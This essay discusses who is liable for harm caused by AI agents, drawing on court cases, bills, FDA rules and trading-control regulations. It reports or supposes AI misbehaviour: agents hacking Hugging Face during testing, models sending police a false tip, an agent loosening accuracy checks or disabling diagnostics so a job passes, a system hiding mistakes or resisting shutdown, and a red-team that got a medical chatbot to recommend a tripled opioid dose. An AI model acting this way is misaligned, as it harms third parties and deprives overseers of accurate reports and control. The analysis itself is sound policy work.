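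One jury's verdict supports only limited conclusions, though, and two California juries cleared Tesla in Autopilot trials in 2023. More than four-fifths of the Miami award is punitive, so its size mostly reflects how badly the jury thought Tesla had behaved. The 33% of fault assigned to Tesla is better evidence of how ordinary people might divide responsibility between a careless supervisor and the maker of the product he was supervising.

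### Medicine: makers that accept liability

In medicine, some makers have accepted liability voluntarily. Digital Diagnostics makes LumineticsCore, the eye test that the FDA authorised in 2018 under the name IDx-DR. The company accepts liability for the test's diagnostic output and carries malpractice insurance, as a doctor would. Its founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, has argued that anyone who sells an autonomous diagnosis should do the same. The American Medical Association's policy is also that developers of autonomous clinical AI are in the best position to manage liability for misdiagnosis and must accept it.

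The company also had a commercial reason. The test is for primary care clinics, where no staff are trained to read a photograph of a retina. If those clinics were liable for diagnoses they couldn't check, few would buy it.

Accepting liability does not mean paying every patient whom the test misses. The FDA authorised the test knowing from the trial results that it would miss some cases. A patient who sued would probably still have to show that something had gone wrong beyond the expected error rate. A clinic that used the test on patients it was not designed for, or that failed to act on a positive result, would remain liable for its own mistake.

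Utah's trial with Doctronic, the chatbot that renews prescriptions, applies the same idea to treatment. The state agreed to relax rules that would otherwise require a licensed professional to make the decision, and attached conditions:

- The chatbot may only renew existing prescriptions, from a list of about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions. The list excludes controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers and most drugs for attention deficit disorder.
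- Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the chatbot may handle that class alone.
- If the chatbot is unsure, it passes the patient to a doctor.
- The company carries malpractice insurance that covers the AI's decisions.

When the trial began, the main evidence of accuracy was Doctronic's own comparison of its chatbot with doctors in 500 urgent-care cases, in which the treatment plans agreed 99.2% of the time. That is encouraging, but urgent care differs from renewing a blood pressure drug for someone whose kidneys may have got worse since their last blood test. Security researchers at Mindgard later got Doctronic's public chatbot to recommend a tripled dose of an opioid. The public chatbot is separate from the Utah service, which cannot renew opioids, so the finding mostly supports restricting which drugs the service can renew.

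Results so far provide little evidence about liability. In July 2026 doctors were still reviewing every order, so a doctor could have caught any error before a patient took the pill. The insurance policy will have its first real test when the chatbot wrongly renews a prescription and nobody reviews the order.

### From cars to general-purpose agents

Interface proposes to treat AI agents much as the UK treats cars. It sorts agents into five levels of autonomy. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close oversight, and the user stays mostly liable. At levels 3 and 4, responsibility begins to move to the developer and to integrators, the companies that build products around somebody else's model. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with very little human involvement, and the developer and provider carry most of the liability. An agent could hand responsibility back by asking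 the user to step in, but only if the user was able and required to do so, which would rule out a question sent to an engineer who was asleep.

The analogy with self-driving cars is weakest on authorisation. In Britain, the user of such a car gets immunity because the government has examined that model and decided that it is safe without a person watching. Nobody does this for a server agent. The customer can often change its level of autonomy in a few seconds, and it would be odd if a company could pass its liability to the developer by switching a setting from "review" to "autonomous". For the analogy to work, a regulator or the developer would have to declare which tasks an agent can do unattended, and liability would shift only for those tasks.

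In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that developers should be strictly liable for much of the harm their systems cause. Under negligence law, a victim has to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. With language models, often nobody knows which precaution would have prevented the harm, so a developer can follow every industry custom, release a dangerous system and owe nothing. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, also questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it took reasonable care, so it has a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of, and to delay a release if it finds none.

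Weil also worries about disasters too large for any company to pay for. If a developer worth $100 billion releases a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion. But the developer cannot lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only $10 million. Weil proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same kind of danger, so that the developer faces the other $990 million before the disaster. The logic is sound, but a court would need an estimate of the 1 in 10,000, and experts disagree about such numbers by several orders of magnitude. Strict liability for ordinary harms is easier to defend, because insurers can price harms that happen often.

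### Washington's bills and the administration's lawsuits

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test in the summer of 2026, members of Congress produced several liability proposals. Only the one drafted by Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, might have helped the small traders who lost a day's sales when the shop's payment page failed.

| Measure | Who would be liable | What a claimant or prosecutor would have to show | Status in early December 2026 |
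|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Senators Hawley and Murphy) | Developers and operators of agents that hack | For developers, a lack of reasonable safeguards; for operators, recklessness | Announced on 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Representative Trahan) | Developers | Harm, even if the developer took reasonable care | Draft released on 7 October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act (Senators Hawley and Durbin) | Companies whose AI systems cause harm | The elements of a product liability claim | Introduced in September 2025 |
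| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software developers | A defect, damage, and a link between them | Applies from 9 December 2026 |

The Hawley–Murphy bill would amend the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. The Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring the cases. "Operator" in this bill means whoever runs the agent, so it covers deployers and users. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, said when previewing the bill on 29 September that AI firms would answer for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. The standard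 for developers looks like negligence with criminal penalties, which is very different from what Weil wants.

The bill is partly a response to the present law's requirement of intent. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on what OpenAI's agents did would produce something like a signed confession. But Leonard Bailey, former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, says in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that he would not bring a charge under the law as it stands.

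Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson also interviewed, thinks there is more room for liability than that. Only the company with the first such incident could say it had no idea its agents might hack someone. By the third or fourth incident, everyone in the industry knows. This resembles an old rule in many American states that makes a dog's owner strictly liable once they know it bites. The argument is persuasive for compensation but weaker for criminal charges, since knowing that something might happen again is different from intending it.

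Ohm prefers strict liability. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports that he would apply it to both developers and deployers when AI-related cyber incidents cause death or serious physical injury. Trahan's draft is broader in one respect. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, writes that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, it would also make suing easier for third parties, whom contracts between developer and customer leave out.

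The AI LEAD Act uses an older approach, product liability. According to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, the Act would classify AI systems as products, so that people could sue over them as they would over a defective ladder. Courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, and the Act would settle that question for AI systems.

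Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, describes the Hawley–Murphy bill as introduced, while LaCasse, writing a day later, refers to plans to introduce it. Either way, all of these bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January, are preparing new AI bills that include company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). A separate Senate draft would give AI firms a duty of care but would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Depending on its wording, the draft could override California's AB 316.

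The Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate". The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new AI task force, warned companies on 9 October to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing.

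Bessent clearly places liability on the maker, but the hammer comparison made by Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, suggests that the user should pay. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that there are few precedents on who pays for a rogue agent's damage or how careful a developer has to be. The threat of a lawsuit deters a company only if its lawyers think the plaintiffs might win. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that current law might hold nobody liable for an agent's act, even if the same act by a person would be a crime.

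### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union will soon have the most developed law based on this view. Its new Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date.

The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. For an AI system this could be nearly as hard as proving negligence, so the directive gives claimants some help. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the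 defect or link is likely. Manufacturers stay liable for defects introduced by later updates under their control, which suits products that change every few weeks.

The directive leaves considerable gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data they don't use professionally, so the small traders who lost a day's sales through the online shop would get nothing under it. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time was not enough for anyone to discover the defect, and AI developers will try that defence. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over careless use of AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

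### What the developer does not know

The main objection to maker liability is that the developer of a general-purpose agent knows very little about where the agent will work. A company that builds driving software can study the roads its cars will use, but the developer of a language model cannot study every customer's servers. In the shop's case, 400 connections was the wrong number only because its database could handle 300, and the model could do damage only because the shop had given it access to production. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland it is unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do.

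A developer's lack of knowledge about a customer's database is a good reason not to make it pay for everything, but a weaker reason for it to pay nothing. The developer can still build an agent that looks up the limit before it changes a setting, or that stops if it cannot find one. The developer also chooses the defaults, and most customers keep them. For example, Microsoft starts new incident response plans in autonomous mode, a decision that affects thousands of servers it has never seen.

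Courts can also divide the liability, as the Miami jury did between McGee, who chose to pick up his phone, and Tesla, which chose where Autopilot would switch on. For the shop, a court might assign one share to the company that gave an agent unsupervised access to production and another to the developer whose agent guessed a number it could have checked. That would reflect what each could have prevented, but the traders would have to sue two companies and pay experts to argue about percentages. Paying victims first from compulsory insurance, as Britain will do with cars, would spare the traders most of that.

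Developers could reduce the uncertainty by stating the conditions under which they will accept liability for an agent operating unattended, much as a level 3 car drives itself only on certain roads. The danger is that they would write the conditions so narrowly that they never had to pay. British car makers can't easily do this because the government decides what to authorise, but there is no equivalent authority for agents.

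Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose sorting AI systems by the risk they pose and by whether some person or organisation can answer for them, and only then deciding who pays. Farrar (2026) explains in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that they took the idea from medieval English law on dogs and wild animals.

| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
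|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | "Pomeranian": a city's advice chatbot. The owner corrects mistakes and compensates people. | "Fox": an open-source model that thousands of people copy and modify. The law mostly tolerates it. |
| Higher risk | "Pit bull": software that prioritises emergency patients or drives a car. It needs closer regulation, and hospitals and manufacturers can be liable. | "Wolf": agents that earn money and create more agents without meaningful oversight. Existing law may reach nobody. |

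The scheme answers part of the objection because it does not require a developer to monitor every copy of its model. If a model has an owner who controls it, the owner is liable. The scheme is less helpful for deciding between developers and deployers, since a dog's owner is usually the person who keeps it, not the breeder. An online shop with a server agent could be treated like the owner of a pit bull, in which case most of the liability would stay with the shop.

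The Hugging Face intrusion seems a poor example of the wolf scenario, though Farrar offers it as one, because OpenAI developed, deployed and used the agents, making it about as clear an owner as an AI system can have. A better example would be a capable model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download and run. Once a stranger has removed its safeguards and is running it on a rented server, the developer can no longer update it or switch it off. Making the developer pay for the harm the model then causes would mean treating the release itself as the dangerous act. Weil's strict liability could extend that far, but this would discourage many developers from publishing their models.

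## The view that a person must take each consequential decision

Making the developer liable settles who pays after an agent has set the connection limit to 400. Some people think that is too late, and that a person should have to decide whether to change the limit before it is changed. On this view, an AI system may read the logs, recommend a limit and even prepare the command, but a person must take every decision that could seriously affect somebody.

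Supporters argue that only a person can fully answer for a decision. An engineer can tell the small traders why she chose 400, and the company can demote or dismiss her if her reasons were bad. Knowing this gives her a reason to look up the database's limit before she chooses. A model has no job to lose, and although it can also produce an explanation, that explanation may have little to do with how it arrived at the number.

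### The responsibility gap

Much of the philosophical debate goes back to Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for using it. If it does something else, the manufacturer answers.
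3. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it acts on after it has left the factory, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict everything it will do.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control.
5. It would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for those actions.

One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may still have programmed the system correctly, because occasional errors are part of how a system learns by trial and error.

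The third premise does not quite fit today's language models, most of which stop learning before release. But the argument still applies, because developers cannot predict what these models will do with an unfamiliar set of logs either. The argument is weaker for legal responsibility, which Matthias mostly treats together with moral responsibility, because strict liability can apply to harm that the defendant could not have prevented. If there is a gap, it is mainly in blame, since victims can still be compensated under the law.

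*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls those who think nothing can close the gap fatalists, and those who think existing institutions can cope with it deflationists. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) denies that control disappears. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon could have left it off, so he is open to blame if it kills the wrong person. That seems right if he knew that the weapon often misidentified people. The argument is less convincing if he had good reason to trust the weapon, because deciding to start a machine is different from deciding what it does next.

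Supporters of human decisions would prevent the gap by having a person take each consequential decision. If an engineer examines the evidence and chooses 400 herself, somebody had control. Matthias rejected this solution as a general answer. He discussed a program that looks for lung cancer cells in places with no experienced pathologist, and pointed out that if an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. He also thought that many machines are too fast for a person to supervise, or have information that the supervisor lacks.

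### Deterrence before the act

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) makes a narrower argument, which is stronger because it works even if there is always someone to blame. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, imagines an agent that has to rescue a physics simulation that keeps failing on a supercomputer. The agent could get the job to finish by loosening the accuracy requirements or switching off a diagnostic that shows a problem. A scientist could do the same, but she would know that a colleague might find out and that her career could suffer.

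The agent has no career to lose. Engineers may retrain it or restrict its access afterwards, but this gives it no reason to hold back when it acts. DeBardeleben calls this "accountability asymmetry", meaning that the consequences of a bad decision fall on the people and institutions around the system, not on the component that chose the action.

One reply is that nobody expects an autopilot to fear dismissal. The airline and the manufacturer are liable, which gives them good reason to make it safe. DeBardeleben partly agrees, but says liability mostly determines who pays after a failure, and something still has to stop the bad action beforehand. He also warns against giving AI systems something to lose, since a system that cared about keeping its authority might hide its mistakes or resist shutdown.

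The asymmetry is real, but it doesn't mean that a person must approve each action. DeBardeleben doesn't claim that it does, and would accept independent checks of which only some are human. Approving every action would also be impractical. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they took roughly 17,600 actions over several days. Reviewing each for ten seconds would have taken one person about 49 hours. Deterrence also works only on people who understand what they are approving. An engineer who doesn't know that the database can handle only 300 connections has no reason to worry about approving 400.

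### Against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, start from risk instead of blame. They reviewed research, product marketing and news reports, listed values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and judged how the risk to each changes as people give up control. At the lowest level of their scale of autonomy, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses tools or determines whether the program continues, and at the highest it writes and runs new code.

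Many of the risks grow with the level of autonomy. A wrong answer at the lowest level goes no further, but at higher levels it may lead the agent to pick the wrong tool and then build several more steps on the mistake. Mitchell and colleagues see benefits in some autonomy but no clear benefit in the top level, and they prefer systems over which people keep some control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found the error.

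The paper measures no accident rates, so it is better evidence that risk rises with autonomy than that risk becomes unacceptable at a particular point. That point is also hard to locate because the paper defines full autonomy in two ways. In the text, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", but in the table of levels it only has to create and run new code, which ordinary coding agents now do routinely. Under the narrower definition in the text, most of today's agents are not fully autonomous, including one that changes a connection limit at two in the morning with a command its owner has allowed.

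### Four criteria for advice to doctors

US law on medical software gives developers a reason to leave the decision to a person. Clinical decision support software helps health professionals make decisions about patients. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some of this software from regulation as a medical device, provided it meets four criteria. If it fails one, its maker may still be able to sell it, but under the FDA's rules for devices. The examples below come from the FDA's guidance and from a presentation by two of its officials, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026).

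| What the software must do | Software that fails |
|---|---|
| 1. Not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic devices | A program that plans treatment for cognitive impairment partly from PET scans |
| 2. Work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines | A program that suggests a diagnosis from information that nobody can verify as coming from accepted sources |
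| 3. Support a health professional or make recommendations to them | An alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis, which also fails criterion 4 |
| 4. Let the professional independently review the basis for the recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software | A program that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours |

The fourth criterion comes closer than anything else in these laws to defining a real human decision. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by explaining in plain language how they built and tested the software and what data they used. The software should also point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. A doctor who can see that a suggested dose rests on a two-year-old kidney test can order a new test. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients or their carers, who would usually find it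 much harder to review the basis for the advice.

The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific answer instead of a list of options failed criterion 3. Developers therefore seemed to need a list even when only one treatment made sense, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may recommend a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

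*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Cooley, says such software can now count as exempt. That goes slightly too far, because a single recommendation still fails criterion 3 and the FDA has only chosen not to act on it. Covington also notes that the FDA has not explained how a developer should judge whether only one option is appropriate.

The change probably matters more to doctors than it seems to. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, it is the step from a shortlist at level 3 to a single recommendation at level 4. For example, a doctor who used to compare three antibiotics on the screen now only has to agree to one.

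The FDA also moved time pressure from criterion 3 to criterion 4. It now considers the degree of automation and the urgency of the decision when it judges whether a professional can review the advice, reasoning that automation bias gets worse when there is no time to consider anything else. Covington expects the FDA's overall approach to stay the same, and the guidance still doesn't define "time-critical". Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that the FDA's only citation on automation bias is an aerospace paper from 2004. One old paper is weak support, but the move makes sense because a doctor with thirty seconds cannot review even a good explanation.

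The guidance is much less useful for systems that act. Covington points out that it doesn't directly address AI or products such as AI-generated prescription renewals, which Doctronic provides in Utah.

### European law: Article 22 and Article 14

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human step in, and can contest the result.

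Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could try to escape it by having an employee confirm whatever the software chose. European data protection authorities therefore said in guidelines revised in 2018 that a token gesture is not enough, and that the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. However, Article 14 does not generally require a person to take each decision, since the amount of oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The strictest rule is for remote biometric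 identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. The start date is now 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

### When the advice already decides

These laws depend on a difference between advising and deciding that may not exist in practice. If a bank's staff reject every applicant who scores below a cutoff, whoever calculates the score has in effect made the decision, and the employee who signs the letter only passes it on.

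*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) measures the operator's responsibility as H(X|Y) / H(X), where X is the operator's action, Y is the system's output, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The ratio is the share of the uncertainty about the operator's action that remains once we know the system's output.

In the paper's example, a sensor alerts a control-room operator that a milk container is empty, and the operator has to decide whether to start cleaning it. Given the costs and the sensor's accuracy, the best policy is to obey every alert, even one the operator suspects is false. The sensor's output then completely determines the operator's action, so both H(X|Y) and the operator's responsibility are zero.

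The measure rewards judgement, but it also rewards unpredictability. If an operator faces two equally likely outputs and ignores the system at random one time in ten, they score about 0.47 without contributing anything useful. A doctor who carefully reviews excellent advice and always agrees with it scores zero. How often people follow advice doesn't show on its own whether they are deciding, so courts have had to look at what else happened.

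In case C-634/21, a woman in Germany could not get a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, supplied information about her. SCHUFA told her her credit score but explained the calculation only in broad terms. It argued that it only provided the score and that its customers made the decisions.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost every case where the credit agency, SCHUFA, gave a low score. The judges also worried about a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would otherwise have had no duty under these rules to do so. SCHUFA was therefore not exempt from Article 22 just because its scores were advisory, though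 the judges left the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

**Mobley v. Workday.** Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and was turned down every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that its customers, not Workday, decide whom to hire.

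In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, held that Workday could be liable for discrimination as the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that its software took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, rather than only applying the employers' criteria. The agent in this claim is Workday, the company, so it doesn't matter that software cannot be a legal agent. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, and in May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join an age discrimination claim. Calling the software advisory did not get Workday out of the case, but these were preliminary rulings and did not decide whether the software had discriminated.

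In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a customer decided to buy a ticket after reading the airline chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement discounts. The answer linked to the correct rule, and Air Canada argued that he could have read it. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It held Air Canada responsible for the bad advice, even though the chatbot only advised and the customer made the decision, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages.

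On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in the AI-generated summaries above its search results (LG München I, 2026). The summaries had linked two local publishers to scams and subscription traps. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the AI had confused the publishers with other companies, and none of the pages it linked to connected them to such practices.

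Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German courts have traditionally held search engines liable for other people's pages only after someone has notified them of an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to extend this protection to Google's AI summaries because the system composes new statements instead of listing existing ones. Google argued that users could check the sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse whoever made it. According to The Decoder, the court also said the summaries would be much less useful if people generally regarded them as unreliable.

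The advisory label did not protect Google, although an ordinary list of links still has the older protection. Careful users would not have been enough to protect the publishers either, since some readers would have believed the summary without checking. In June, So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that the ruling was not final and that Google was preparing an appeal. Vetrugno sees German courts converging on the same result, including those in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The law firm SKW Schwarz is more cautious and finds that the Munich court and a second German court took different approaches.

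### Stronger decisions, or fewer

Supporters of human decisions can accept all of these outcomes. They would say the trouble in the SCHUFA case was that the bank employee who had the final say hardly used it. The court's test supports them, because it depends on how heavily the lender relies on the score. If the staff also looked at an applicant's income and history, and departed from the score when it was misleading, the score would be much less likely to count as the decision. Similarly, an employer whose recruiter had read Mobley's application could give him reasons, which is hard to do for a rejection sent in the middle of the night.

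Supporters of this view can also point to incentives. Schneier (2026) warns in *AI and Liability* that letting companies blame faulty AI would encourage them to replace human writers, lawyers and doctors with cheaper software.

The reply works less well for Air Canada and Google. Air Canada's customers and Google's readers were already making the decisions, but they lacked the knowledge to make them well. To put a competent person in charge, the airline would have to have an employee check every answer, and then it would hardly need the chatbot. Matthias raised the same objection to the cancer program. Making the company liable for what its system tells people is cheaper than checking every answer and probably does more good.

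Even for loans, making a serious decision takes a person much longer than signing off on one. If a bank refuses 1,000 applications a week and spends fifteen minutes reviewing each one, it needs 250 hours of work, or six to seven full-time employees. That may be reasonable when someone could lose a home because of a refusal, provided the reviewers actually catch mistakes. For an agent that makes thousands of small changes a night, somebody would have to pick out the few that need a person, and raising a connection limit from 100 to 400 might not look like one of them.

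## The view that limits set in advance should replace approval of each action

A week earlier, an engineer at the online shop could have written a rule that rejects any connection limit above 250, because the database can handle only 300. The agent could then have adjusted the setting as often as it needed to, and its attempt to choose 400 would have failed without anyone having to judge at two in the morning whether that was too many.

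On this view, people should set limits in advance on what a system may do, and nobody should have to approve each action within those limits. Whoever sets the limits, tests them and can stop the system is accountable for what it does. A company already gives general approval when it sets up an agent, and supporters want that approval to be specific enough for someone to check and answer for.

The case for setting limits in advance is strongest when actions are too fast or too numerous for a person to approve. An engineer who has to approve thousands of changes a night will soon stop reading them, but she can read twenty rules once and think about each. The US has had detailed rules of this kind for stock trading since 2010.

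### The US market access rule

Only members can send orders directly to a stock exchange, so most investors go through a broker. Some brokers used to let customers with very fast trading programs send orders under the broker's identity, without checking the orders first. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, ended this with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies the rule to brokers' own trading as well as their customers'.

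The text of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3-5* (2011), requires controls at several points:

1. The broker sets a credit or capital limit for each customer and for itself. If an order would take the total over the limit, the broker's system rejects it before it reaches the exchange.
2. The system also rejects orders that look like mistakes, because the price or size is outside a set range or the order seems to duplicate an earlier one.
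3. It blocks orders that would break the law, such as those from someone who may not trade a particular share, and only people whom the broker has authorised can use the connection.
4. After a trade, the broker's surveillance staff immediately receive a report of it.

Suppose a customer has a limit of $1 million and its program sends buy orders worth $30,000 each. The first 33, worth $990,000 in total, go through without anyone looking at them, and the system rejects the 34th.

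The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a hedge fund cannot run the checks itself. This makes sense because a fund that profits from speed has a reason to loosen them. The broker may assign some of the legal checks to a customer that is also a registered broker and knows the final investor better, but remains responsible for them. At least once a year, the broker must review how well the controls work and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule, which makes the chief executive accountable for the controls rather than for any particular order.

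### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 a faulty software update cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The software sent orders by itself, but it was ordinary code, not AI.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble came from a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out a customer's order in smaller pieces until the whole order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted the filled shares to another part of the program. After the move, Power Peg could no longer stop when an order was filled, but Knight did not retest it and kept the old code on its servers.

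In July 2012 Knight updated its order router, the program that sends orders to exchanges, so that customers could join a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. Nobody noticed, because Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the installation.

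At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's systems began emailing a group of staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which kept buying and selling shares for orders it had already filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

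Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it, and the monitoring screen did not display it. At that morning's average pace, Knight was adding more than $2 million every second, so a limit that blocked orders would have stopped the router almost immediately. Instead, engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and Power Peg started up on those as well.

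Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) announced the case as the first enforcement action under the market access rule. It penalised Knight because the firm had no adequate check between the router and the market, no firm-wide capital limit that could block orders, and poor procedures for installing code and handling emergencies. No one had approved a bad order, and the SEC didn't need to show that anyone had. By the SEC's account, Knight had been breaking the rule since at least July 2011, so it would have been in breach even if the technician had remembered the eighth server.

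The case gives less reason to think that such rules prevent accidents. Knight had reviewed its own controls and concluded that they complied, but it had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" for complying, a drafting error that the SEC accepted as unintentional. The trading loss was also 38 times as large as the penalty. The risk of such a loss had already given Knight a very good financial reason to install better limits, and it still hadn't done so.

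### Named jobs and a kill function

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the industry calls RTS 6, sets out who does what inside the firm in more detail than the American rule does.

| | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before an order leaves | Credit or capital, price, size and duplicates | Price, value, volume, number of messages and repeated executions |
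| Approval of new software | No named person | Someone chosen by senior management authorises each algorithm and substantial update |
| Live monitoring | Surveillance staff receive immediate reports of trades | The trader in charge and an independent risk team both watch, with alerts within five seconds |
| Emergency stop | No explicit requirement | The firm must be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately |
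| Yearly check | Review, and certification by the chief executive | Self-assessment that senior management approves, with tests at twice the recent peak volume |

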